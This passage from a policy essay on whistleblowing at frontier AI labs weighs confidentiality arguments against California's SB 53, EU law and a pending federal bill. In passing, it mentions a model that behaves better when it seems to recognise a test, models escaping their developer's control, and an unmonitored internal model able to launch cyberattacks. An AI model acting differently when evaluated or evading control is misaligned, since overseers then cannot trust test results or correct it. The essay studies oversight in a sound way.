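The reply is that Ding warned nobody. He broke existing rules, and nothing the letter's signatories proposed would have protected him. His case supports controls on copying, but much of what the signatories want to say requires no copying. For example, an employee can tell a reporter, without taking any documents, that her company cut its testing time from a month to a week.

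The files also give a rough idea of how much confidential information falls outside trade secrets. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026), citing earlier Reuters coverage, puts the total at about 14,000 pages of technical information, of which 105 (less than 1%) contained trade secrets. The Department of Justice counted differently, describing more than two thousand pages of confidential information that contained trade secrets, so the proportion is uncertain.

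An honest employee may still reveal more than she realises. Suppose she complains that managers ignored safety problems with a training method for six months before abandoning it. A rival about to try the method now knows that it may fail, and saves six months. Saunders's distinction between trade secrets and other confidential information only works if staff can tell them apart, and sometimes they can't. This is a good reason for staff to ask an independent expert before they publish, but a much weaker reason to forbid them from publishing anything.

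### Trust between safety staff and their colleagues

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI made the best-known objection to the letter in a June 2024 thread addressed to its signatories, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length. Achiam agreed that most professions that manage risk end up with some kind of whistleblower protection, and that public discussion of AGI risk is critically important. But he thought that disclosing confidential information from frontier labs could be "outright dangerous" however good the motive. He also thought the signatories had asked for something much broader than they needed, since protection for discussing risk without confidential material would have been enough.

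Achiam's other reason was about trust. He wrote that lab staff who cared about AGI risk had always been free to say so in public, and that they constantly discussed their estimates of the chance of doom. Lab leaders had allowed and even supported this, although a company has plenty of reasons to dislike it, as long as staff did not share confidential information. Achiam feared that the letter would upset this arrangement, because product staff would stop inviting safety researchers to meetings and sensitive discussions if the researchers announced that they might "scuttle your launch", or disparage it later, whenever they felt morally obliged to. He still thought that whistleblower protections had to exist in some form.

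Safety staff who are in the meeting can prevent a danger that a public warning could only reveal, which strengthens Achiam's argument. In the earlier example, the chance that a company's safety measures were inadequate was 20% whether or not staff could speak. Suppose instead that free speech leads product teams to shut out safety staff, and that the chance rises to *p*. With the earlier numbers, outsiders lose 58 on average if measures are inadequate (0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 100) and 3 if they are adequate (0.1 × 30). Their expected loss is therefore 58*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 55*p*. With *p* at 20% this is 14, as before. Once *p* reaches about 30%, the expected loss is higher than the 19.4 that outsiders would lose under a gag.

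So if product teams reacted badly enough to make inadequate safety 50% more likely, the benefit of free speech would disappear. Nobody has measured how they would react. The calculation also overstates the benefit of free speech in one respect, since people who are no longer invited to meetings will know of fewer problems to warn about.

Amanda Askell of Anthropic disputed the prediction. She replied that colleagues had sought her out for launch discussions to hear her ethical concerns, even though they knew she could delay or stop the launch. She said they did this because they didn't want to launch if there was a serious concern, and they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience suggests that people who are willing to block a launch won't necessarily be shut out. But she was describing objections made inside the company, and Achiam was also worried about people who criticise the launch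 outside it afterwards. Colleagues may welcome an employee into a meeting because they expect her to keep what she hears there to herself.

Jacob Hilton, one of the signatories, argued that protecting only non-confidential discussion would not be enough, because AI companies reassure the public mainly through voluntary commitments and the public has no good way to tell whether a company is keeping them. A team might find, for instance, that it has too little time to run the tests its company has promised. That fact is confidential. Under Achiam's narrower rule, a team member could say in public that AI might kill everyone but not that her company had broken its promise about testing, even though the second statement would be far more useful to a legislator.

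The arrangement Achiam described may also not have existed. Mowshowitz was not convinced that there was only one red line, since OpenAI's staff did not talk in public as though they could express views close to his. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and now works at METR, wrote that many researchers and lab employees, including her, had felt unable to share their criticisms honestly beyond a few people they trusted. She held back partly because she wanted a reputation for keeping agreements, so that labs would trust her with confidential information. That reason supports Achiam's account of how trust works, but her experience contradicts his account of how freely people spoke.

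In 2025, when Achiam was OpenAI's head of mission alignment, NBC News reported that the company had sent broad subpoenas to seven non-profits that had criticised it. According to TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (2025), he said publicly that this didn't seem great, and that he was speaking "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career". The subpoenas were already public, so he was following his own rule, but he still worried about his career. In July 2026, he signed *Pacing the Frontier* along with OpenAI's chief research officer and Anthropic's chief executive, as Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). Company leaders seem quite relaxed about warnings that concern AI in general, but criticising one's own employer seems riskier, even without revealing a secret.

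### Candour inside the company

Leaks meant to inform the public could leave less information for anyone to find. People will write fewer frank messages if any of them might end up in a newspaper. An engineer who thinks a test was inadequate may tell her manager in person instead of writing it down, and a year later nobody can establish who knew about the problem. Managers may also share documents with fewer people, so that safety staff see less, as do regulators and outside evaluators who rely on the company's records.

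This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly indirect. In June 2024 CNBC published messages from an internal OpenAI Slack channel in which an employee who had just resigned said that their trust in the company's leaders "has been completely broken". Anyone at OpenAI who read the story learned that a post in that channel could reach the press, but it is not known whether they then wrote less. Ding's lawyers argued that a wide range of Google's employees and contractors could see many of the documents he took. That defence gives a company an obvious reason to let fewer people see such documents, though this would be a response to theft rather than to whistleblowing.

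Fear of leaks is only one reason to avoid writing things down. When companies sue each other, courts can order them to hand over internal messages. OpenAI subpoenaed the non-profits for their communications about two of its opponents, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Staff may also fear their managers more than they fear journalists. A rule against leaking helps with neither problem. Aviation authorities deal with a similar difficulty by taking safety reports in confidence, so that staff can speak candidly to someone besides their employer.

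The candour argument applies mainly to deliberation, meaning drafts, half-formed opinions and disagreements between named colleagues, because people need to be able to say foolish things while they work out what they think. The argument is much less persuasive for finished decisions, such as the exit agreements that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. Nobody needed those agreements kept secret in order to speak frankly in a meeting. Kokotajlo complained that the company had changed course only under public pressure, after the documents became public.

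### Racing

Even accurate news about a model can make competitors work faster. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) considers openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He judges that more openness would be mostly good for society in the short term. The longer-term effects are more complicated, partly because judging them depends on whether one wants to benefit people alive today or gives equal weight to future generations. Someone who cares only about the present generation may accept more risk to have the benefits sooner.

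Bostrom thought openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good by both standards. He was more worried about openness about source code, science and "possibly capability". It could narrow the gap between competitors around the time advanced AI arrives, and make it more likely that a developer can win only by avoiding every safety method that takes time or limits performance. He also wrote that developers racing to be first may accept a higher risk of human extinction or a similar disaster to move faster.

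Suppose, for example, that the leading company is six months ahead of its nearest rival and needs four months to make its model safe. It can finish the safety work and still be first. If a leak about its training method saves the rival three months, the lead shrinks to three months, and the company must choose between finishing that work and being first. News that the model exists, without details of the method, might save the rival one month by showing which line of research is worth pursuing, but the remaining five months would still be enough. A leak that the company is skipping the safety work saves the rival no time, and might lead a regulator to require that work. If an employee instead releases the safety technique, the rival may need less time to make its own model safe.

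Insiders' warnings often reveal something about capability. An employee who says that an unreleased model can do most of her research for her is also telling rivals that this is possible and worth paying for. How much this matters depends largely on how much it would speed rivals up. Kokotajlo thinks they are already going about as fast as they can, which would make the effect small. But a rival's managers can still move more staff and computing power to a project after learning that it has worked elsewhere, so some effect seems likely.

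Companies also announce capabilities themselves, often in detail, when it helps to attract customers and investors. If a company plans to publish a model's test scores in two months, it can object only that an employee who discloses them now has given rivals a two-month head start. This reply is weaker if the company intends to keep the model secret for a year or more, because the news could then do more to speed up rivals, though the public would also have more reason to want to know.

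Bostrom was analysing openness in general rather than asking whether employees should be able to override their employer. A leak differs from a published paper because rivals may not believe it or may find it too vague to use. Bostrom also notes that firms publish research partly because doing original work builds their skills and keeps them up to date with the field, so their choices about what to share may not be the safest ones. The racing argument also leaves out the risk that secrecy will concentrate power. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, wrote that many people are "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to create AGI and determine its values.

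### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for tighter security at OpenAI, and in April 2024 the company dismissed him over a document he had shared. He had worked on its superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. Most of the public details come from his interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Mowshowitz summarises.

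Aschenbrenner says he wrote a memo warning that OpenAI needed to protect its model weights and algorithmic secrets from espionage, especially by the Chinese Communist Party. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board. He says human resources then gave him an official warning for sharing it and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive.

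He later learned that he was being fired for leaking. Six months earlier he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers, after removing what he considered confidential. He says the only confidential item OpenAI could point to was a line about planning for AGI in 2027–2028, and that this was already part of his team's public mission. He says the company objected to his conversations with outsiders about policy, and accused him of being unforthcoming during its investigation because he couldn't remember whom he had sent the document to. He also says someone told him explicitly that without the security memo he would have been warned, not fired. OpenAI offered him equity worth nearly $1 million if he signed its exit documents, and he refused.

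This is Aschenbrenner's side of the story, including his account of why OpenAI fired him. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI had not responded publicly more than a week after Aschenbrenner gave that account. Platformer wrote at the time only that OpenAI had reportedly fired him for leaking.

Someone who favours confidentiality could defend the dismissal even on these facts. Aschenbrenner decided for himself what was safe to send outside, which is what Achiam objected to, and caring about security doesn't exempt anyone from the rules. The defence would be stronger if the line about AGI had been a secret. If it was public, OpenAI used a confidentiality rule to punish someone who had revealed nothing of value and had taken his main concern to the board, as supporters of confidentiality generally want people to do. A rule that covers all non-public information gives managers wide discretion over whom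 to punish, since most people who talk about their work will eventually break it. A narrower rule would have made it easier to tell whether Aschenbrenner had done anything wrong.

### Which secrets the arguments justify

These arguments differ a good deal in strength depending on what an employee wants to reveal.

| Information | Harm from publishing it | Is a ban justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Rivals or criminals could run the model | Yes |
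| Training methods and chip designs | Rivals catch up, with less time for safety | Yes, with a confidential route to experts if the method is itself dangerous |
| Unrepaired security holes | Attackers can use them | Yes, at least until the company repairs them |
| What an unreleased model can do | Rivals may speed up, by a disputed amount | Sometimes, and usually for a limited time |
| Frank discussions between colleagues | People may write less down | To some extent, but much less for final decisions |
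| Broken safety commitments | Colleagues may trust safety staff less | Only weakly, unless the details would help attackers |
| Criticism based on public facts | None of the harms above | No |

The first three rows cover most of what a thief would want, but legislators need very little of it. Even Aschenbrenner, who worried about espionage more than most of his colleagues, asked OpenAI to protect its weights and algorithms. Achiam's argument is the main reason to keep broken commitments confidential. It depends on how product staff would react, and companies could reduce the damage by giving safety staff the right to attend launch discussions.

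These arguments don't support a non-disparagement clause. Criticism based on public facts doesn't reveal a company's methods to rivals or give colleagues reason to worry that their private messages will be exposed. It may well harm the company's reputation and make hiring harder, but those are business reasons for wanting silence. Achiam's own proposal would have allowed people to speak.

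## The view that insiders should report through protected channels

People who favour protected channels think an insider who knows something alarming about an unreleased model should tell somebody who will keep the secret and has the power to act on it. They want her to go first to an office inside the company. If that fails, or she has good reason to think it would, they want her to go to a public authority that can handle confidential material. They also want both reports to be protected disclosures, which means the law forbids the company to punish her for making them.

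In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) argue that protecting such reports places little burden on a company, which can comply by not retaliating and doesn't have to delay a product or change how it works. They note that even commentators who usually oppose AI regulation, such as Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reacted favourably to California's whistleblower bill. In a statement from the Office of Senator Coons (2025), Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has proposed a federal law, called whistleblowers one of the best ways to help Congress keep pace with the industry.

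In the earlier numerical example, if staff can speak publicly and each warning does *k* units of harm by helping attackers or rivals, the expected loss is 14 + 0.2*k*. Suppose a confidential report does no such harm, but the authority acts on only a fraction *a* of warnings and is equally likely to act on correct and mistaken ones. The expected loss is then 20 − 6*a*, so confidential reporting is better when *k* is above 30(1 − *a*). If the authority acts on half of all warnings, the threshold is 15, which is half the loss from delaying the model.

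Reporting to an authority could lead to a lower expected loss than warning the public, even when publication is harmless. If the authority acted on every correct warning and used the company's records to dismiss half of the false alarms, the expected loss would be 12.8, compared with 14 when staff warn the public. If it never acted, the loss would be 20, the same as if nobody had spoken.

### What companies promise their staff

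The January 12 version of OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) applies to employees, interns, agents, outside workers and anyone else who provides services to the company. It treats misconduct and AI safety concerns separately. Misconduct means breaking a law, regulation or company policy, or creating a workplace health and safety risk. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society, so staff can report a danger even if no one has broken a law.

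OpenAI prefers that staff raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions about research and launches, because judging a concern takes a lot of context. But anyone can take a concern to the compliance team at any time, openly or through an anonymous "Integrity Line". OpenAI says it cannot access the technical data that would identify someone who reports anonymously, though it can still send them questions through the system.

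The company handles the two kinds of report differently. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, assigns an investigator, and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team may conclude that they are, or it may pass the concern to senior leaders, the internal safety advisory group or the board's safety committee. The company sets no similar deadlines for this review, which it says is not a formal investigation.

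This makes some sense, since a disagreement about whether a model is safe enough isn't an accusation. But it gives the compliance team a lot of discretion over what the board hears. It also sends some reports of broken commitments down the slower route. The policy lists failure to comply with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern. Only an *intentional* violation of a safety policy counts as misconduct, and an employee who finds that her team skipped a required test may not know whether that was intentional.

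OpenAI staff are "always free" to report concerns to an outside authority without telling the company first. The authorities include regulators, law enforcement and Congress, and the company mentions reporting potentially catastrophic safety issues to the California Attorney General. Journalists are not on the list, and OpenAI counts unauthorised disclosure to the media as misconduct and asks other staff to report it.

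OpenAI's policy falls short of the anonymous process that the letter's signatories wanted. It allows staff to contact regulators directly but has no role for an independent organisation, and it doesn't guarantee that the board will hear a concern. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) offers a partial substitute called Third Opinion, which lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information.

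OpenAI forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, including subtle forms such as isolating a colleague. It does not count "honest feedback or performance management" as retaliation, but managers can easily disguise punishment as either, and outsiders will struggle to tell the difference. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The public facts fit either account. If an employee has only a company policy to rely on, and no statute, the company itself decides such a dispute.

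Some of Anthropic's promises go further in one respect. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out how it would manage dangerous capabilities, Anthropic promised to let staff anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to the officer in charge of it. Reports about that officer's conduct could go to the board. Anthropic also promised not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from raising safety concerns *publicly*, which is close to the first commitment in the 2024 letter. However, the reporting process was narrower than OpenAI's because it covered only breaches of one policy, so employees could not use it to report dangers that the policy overlooked.

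AIWI's Publish Your Policies campaign asks AI companies to publish their whistleblowing rules and evidence of how well they work. In mid-2025 OpenAI was the only large AI developer that had published its full whistleblowing policy, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades the companies on safety. Anthropic has since published one.

A published policy lets a prospective employee compare companies' promises before she takes a job, and lets outsiders notice gaps like those above. It doesn't show whether the company keeps its promises. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many concerns staff raised, how many reached the board, how many changed a decision, and how many of the people who raised them were still employed a year later. OpenAI's policy doesn't commit the company to publishing any of these figures. The figures would need some explanation, since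 a company with few reports may have few problems or a frightened staff, but even a rough count would be more informative than the text of a policy.

### California's two statutes

California Labor Code section 1102.5 protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation. She doesn't have to be right about the law. She can report to a government agency, a person with authority over her, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the violation. Her employer may not adopt a rule that prevents such reports, or punish her for making one or for refusing to take part in a violation.

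The section exempts rules that protect trade secrets, so an employer has an argument against someone who hands over a training method. But an employee has a reasonable chance of winning if she can show that her report contributed to her dismissal, because the employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a fairly high standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. Another California law, SB 497, creates a presumption of retaliation if the employer punishes her within 90 days of the report.

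SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, adds protection against some dangers that break no law. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main whistleblower provisions work as follows:

- **Who may report.** A "covered employee" is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These include deaths caused by loss of control over a model, and theft of model weights that leads to injury.
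- **What she may report.** She needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53's rules on publishing and reporting safety information.
- **Whom she may tell.** The law protects reports to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem.
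- **Contracts.** The company may not make or enforce a rule or contract that prevents these reports, or sign one that prevents a covered employee from making a report under section 1102.5.
- **An anonymous channel.** A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. It must update the person who reported every month and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses.

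The anonymous channel that SB 53 requires gives the board information that OpenAI's policy would let the compliance team withhold. SB 53 also entitles a covered employee who raises a safety concern to monthly updates on what the company is doing about it, whereas OpenAI promises in its policy only to tell her when its review is over.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The company's model must create a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident or course of conduct. It must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. An employee who thinks a chatbot is worsening the delusions of thousands of vulnerable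 users probably has no protection under this part of the law, even if she has strong evidence.

The definition of a covered employee excludes more people. An engineer who maintains the computers used for training may be the first to notice that a model is running where it shouldn't be, but SB 53 doesn't protect her if she reports it unless her job involves safety incidents. The definition also doesn't mention contractors, former employees or board members. The limit on contracts applies only to the disclosures SB 53 protects, so a company can still forbid a covered employee to tell a newspaper what she may tell the Attorney General.

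### The European Union

EU law protects a much wider group. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive, adopted in 2019, has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act. According to the European appendix to OpenAI's policy, the directive covers employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors, subcontractors, suppliers, shareholders, board members, volunteers and trainees, as well as people who help them report.

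An insider can report to her employer, to a national authority or to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025, before the directive's protections applied to the AI Act. Once an insider shows that she reported and suffered harm at work, her employer has to prove that it acted for another reason. Employers can't use a contract to take away these rights.

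The directive also protects some disclosures to the public. An insider may go public if she reported the problem to an authority and nobody took appropriate action in time. She may also do so if she reasonably believes that the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, that reporting to the authority would expose her to retaliation, or that someone might conceal or destroy the evidence. This is fairly close to the letter's request for protection "after other processes have failed", and the legal deadlines partly solve the problem of who decides that a process has failed. An authority normally has three months to give feedback, which is a long time if a company is about to release a dangerous model.

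The protection covers reports of breaches of EU law, including acts that defeat the purpose of a rule without strictly violating it. It doesn't help an insider report a danger that the AI Act doesn't address. For example, the Act's duties for general-purpose models mostly don't apply to a model that a company uses only for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A researcher in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, but European law would probably do little to stop an American employer from firing her.

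### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover more people and a wider range of dangers than SB 53. Senator Grassley introduced the bill (S.1792) on May 15, 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The companion bill in the House of Representatives is H.R.3460.

The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report weaknesses that might let a foreign country or anyone else steal AI technology, AI-related violations of federal law, or a company's failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a regulator, the Attorney General, any member or committee of Congress, or someone in the company with authority to deal with the problem.

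Bullock and Arnold think the protection for reporting dangers is the most important part, because technology often changes faster than the law. This protection could cover the employee in LawAI's biological weapons example, who had no violation of the law to report.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis from AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, call the wording about an appropriate response unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. They argue that an employee would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company responded inadequately, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to a token response. They want Congress to delete the phrase and protect reports of the danger itself, as the law for federal employees already does.

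They seem right to want the simpler wording, but they may overstate the burden. The bill protects anyone who *reasonably believes* that the company failed to respond, so an employee wouldn't need to prove the failure. She would still have to guess what a court would consider reasonable, since nobody has defined an appropriate response. That might discourage her from reporting if her company had done something about a danger but, in her view, too little.

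Under the bill, no agreement, policy or condition of employment could waive the rights it creates, and a company couldn't use an arbitration clause to keep a dispute out of court. Section 43J of the UK's Employment Rights Act already voids contract terms that prevent protected disclosures. Even a void clause can deter people, so Gitau and colleagues propose making it unlawful to impose one, a change modelled on a US securities regulation, Rule 21F-17.

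An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and eventually sue. If she won, she could get her job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses. It is unclear whether back pay includes equity that hasn't yet vested. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures showing that the median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If a court counted only salary, double back pay would roughly equal her normal pay, without the extra money that the bill intends as a deterrent.

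The bill doesn't mention immigration status either. Many AI researchers in the United States hold visas that depend on their employer, so a researcher who loses her job could have to leave the country before any court hears her case. Gitau and colleagues propose letting her stay and work for up to two years while her complaint is pending, with renewals if necessary.

It is doubtful that any of this will become law. The bill went to the Senate committee responsible for labour, and 22 groups later sent its chairman a letter of support, according to the Office of Senator Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech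 Industry Insiders* (2026). The failed attempt may be little indication of how many senators oppose the bill. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) describes senators from both parties blocking a range of bills in the same way in the last week before they left to campaign.

As of December 2026, Congress has until its session ends in early January to pass the bill. Otherwise the bill will lapse and someone will have to introduce it again. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator and has won a seat in the House, has included AI whistleblower protections in his plans, as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes. A Republican president would still have to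 sign any bill, unless two-thirds of each chamber overrode him. His administration has already opposed Utah's HB 286, which would have let AI whistleblowers sue. That bill died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### A contractor who finds a dangerous model

Suppose a large AI company in San Francisco hires Priya, a self-employed security specialist, for four months to review who can use its internal systems. She discovers that several hundred employees have access to an unreleased model that is extremely good at breaking into computer networks. The model often runs overnight, and nobody monitors what it does. She thinks one careless instruction could start an attack that causes billions of dollars in damage.

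Nothing has gone wrong so far. The company has sent the state the risk summaries that SB 53 requires and has followed its own published safety framework, which is vague about monitoring. As far as Priya can tell, the company hasn't broken any law. She tells the manager who hired her, and he thanks her but does nothing. She now wants to tell the California Attorney General.

Section 1102.5 doesn't help Priya, because she isn't an employee and has no violation to report. SB 53 covers this sort of danger, since the catastrophes it describes include an unsupervised cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion of damage. But it protects only employees. Priya could argue that she is legally an employee whatever her contract calls her, because California presumes that most workers are unless the company can show otherwise. She would also have to persuade a court that reviewing access to internal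 systems made her responsible for managing safety incidents. She might win both arguments, but she could hardly rely on that when deciding whether to report.

The federal bill would cover her as an independent contractor. Because her manager did nothing, she would have good grounds to believe that the company had failed to respond appropriately. If he had instead ordered a monthly review of the model's activity, the company could say it had responded, and a court would have to decide whether she could reasonably think the review inadequate.

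If she worked in the company's Dublin office, the EU directive would cover her as a contractor, but only for reporting breaches of EU law, and the AI Act largely exempts models used only internally. A company policy like OpenAI's would let her contact the Attorney General and would promise her protection. If the company then did not renew her contract, she would have to ask the company itself to enforce that promise.

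The next table shows how the American rules would treat other people who reported the same danger to the Attorney General.

| Who reports the danger | Section 1102.5 | SB 53 | Federal bill, if Congress passes it | A policy like OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who manages safety incidents | No | Yes | Yes, if she reasonably thinks the response inadequate | Yes |
| Employee on an unrelated team | No | No | Yes, on the same condition | Yes |
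| Independent contractor | No | Probably not | Yes, on the same condition | Yes |
| Employee of an outside evaluator | No | No | Probably not | Perhaps, if she provides services to the company |

The answers change if the company lied to the state, for example by claiming in its summary that it monitored all internal use of the model. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so employees would have a violation to report, and section 1102.5 would protect every employee who reasonably suspected it. Priya would still have to show that she was an employee. Rules that make companies describe their safety measures therefore increase the number of people who can safely report problems with those measures.

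A separate federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could affect this by setting national safety rules for the most advanced models and replacing state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, according to the office of Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, it would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. Trahan has since proposed letting states keep more protective laws. Section 1102.5 also covers violations of federal law, so California employees would lose little protection if the federal duties were as strict as the state ones.

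### What the authority can do with a report

Protection against retaliation is of limited use if the authority can't understand a report. An employee might tell the Attorney General's office that a model behaves better when it seems to recognise a test. A lawyer there would need a specialist's help to judge whether the finding was sound and how much it mattered. Such specialists are scarce, and AI companies pay them very well. The office could consult outside experts, but would then have to share the secret with more people.

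A harder problem is that the officials who receive a report may lack the legal power to act on it. California's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks SB 53's reporting rules or its own safety framework, but there is no such breach in Priya's case. SB 53 protects an employee who reports a lawful danger but gives nobody the power to order the company to remove it. The Attorney General could ask the company to explain itself, which might embarrass it into acting, or could pass the report to a federal agency that may have no more power than he does.

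Some other authorities have stronger powers, or may get them. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models and make them restrict or withdraw a model that poses a serious risk, although its power over purely internal models is doubtful. The FRONTIER Act would let the US Secretary of Commerce suspend a company's internal use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring. Priya's report could be very useful to an official with that power, who might otherwise never learn that the model exists.

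Narrow coverage also keeps useful information from the authorities. Gitau and colleagues are particularly concerned about outside evaluators, who may find that a company reported only its favourable results or arranged a test to make a model look less capable. METR's staff, for example, aren't employed by the companies whose internal models they examined, so the federal bill probably wouldn't protect them if those companies retaliated. Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone a company has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

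The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an earlier federal law, shows how much the definition of who is covered can matter. It protected employees of publicly traded companies who reported fraud. The senators who wrote it later complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many of them because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress widened the law in 2010. The main argument for narrow coverage is that each additional person with a right to disclose secrets makes leaks a little more likely. That is a weak reason to exclude contractors and evaluators who already know the secrets and could disclose them only to officials required to handle them carefully.

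People who think the public must hear the warning disagree most strongly with this view. If staff report everything in confidence, outsiders can learn almost nothing about a company's safety from their public silence, because the Attorney General might have received no reports or fifty. SB 53 helps a little by requiring the Attorney General to publish anonymised, combined information about covered employees' reports every year from 2027. This information may show that concerns are becoming more common, but probably not which company they are about or whether anyone dealt with them.

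Kokotajlo objects that the government may itself want the secret kept. A law can reduce this risk by letting insiders choose among several recipients. The federal bill covers reports to any member of Congress, so an employee who distrusted the president's officials could go to a senator from the other party, who could hold a hearing. But the more politicians she can tell, the less sure her company can be that its secrets will stay confidential.

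Gitau and colleagues would add a last resort like the EU's, protecting disclosures to the public when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. They exclude classified information. They describe protection for going directly to the public as unprecedented in the United States, which isn't quite right. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that federal whistleblower law protected Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about plans to remove marshals from some long flights, because no statute specifically prohibited his disclosure. MacLean was a government employee, and AI company staff have no equivalent federal protection, but Congress could extend the same principle to them.

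## The view that companies should be made to disclose

An employee who reports a danger takes a personal risk for other people's benefit, even where the law protects her, and perhaps no one who works with a dangerous model will be willing to take it. Some people therefore think the company should have the duty to disclose dangers. The company already has the test results and can pay lawyers to decide what to redact, and a fine usually hurts it far less than dismissal hurts a researcher.

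### The Ball–Kokotajlo proposal

Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo made this case in *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (TIME, 2024). Ball was then a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, a research institute that generally favours free markets. They said they still disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor had vetoed a few weeks earlier. But they agreed that democratic debate about AI policy is impossible while the public, and even many experts, have no idea what the companies are building. A misinformed public might pass harmful laws or fail to pass necessary ones.

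They proposed four measures, which legislators could require or companies could adopt voluntarily:

1. **New capabilities.** A company tells the public when it first observes a major new capability, as its own safety plan defines one. It doesn't have to explain how it achieved the capability, and a government institute could make the announcement without naming the company.
2. **Training goals.** A company publishes the goals and principles it trains its models to follow, so that users can tell intended behaviour from unintended behaviour.
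3. **Safety cases.** A company publishes its safety cases, including those for internal models. It may redact sensitive material, and it doesn't need a regulator's approval.
4. **Whistleblower protections.** Employees can safely report violations of the law or extreme risks.

The measure on new capabilities would give rivals much less useful information than a leaked training method would. However, it depends on the thresholds in the company's own safety plan, so a company with vague thresholds would rarely have to announce anything. Anonymity would do little to hide which company made a disclosure, since only a few companies train frontier models.

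Ball and Kokotajlo included the fourth measure because they thought whistleblowers were essential to making companies obey the law and keep their own commitments. So even this proposal relies partly on employees, though it puts most of the burden on companies.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball later proposed with Ramakrishnan that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. This suits disclosure quite well, because outsiders learn little about what a company does between releases if its duty to disclose begins with the release of a model.

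### Why companies don't volunteer bad news

A legal duty to disclose might be unnecessary, according to a well-known economic argument. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that sellers will reveal everything they know if buyers treat silence as bad news.

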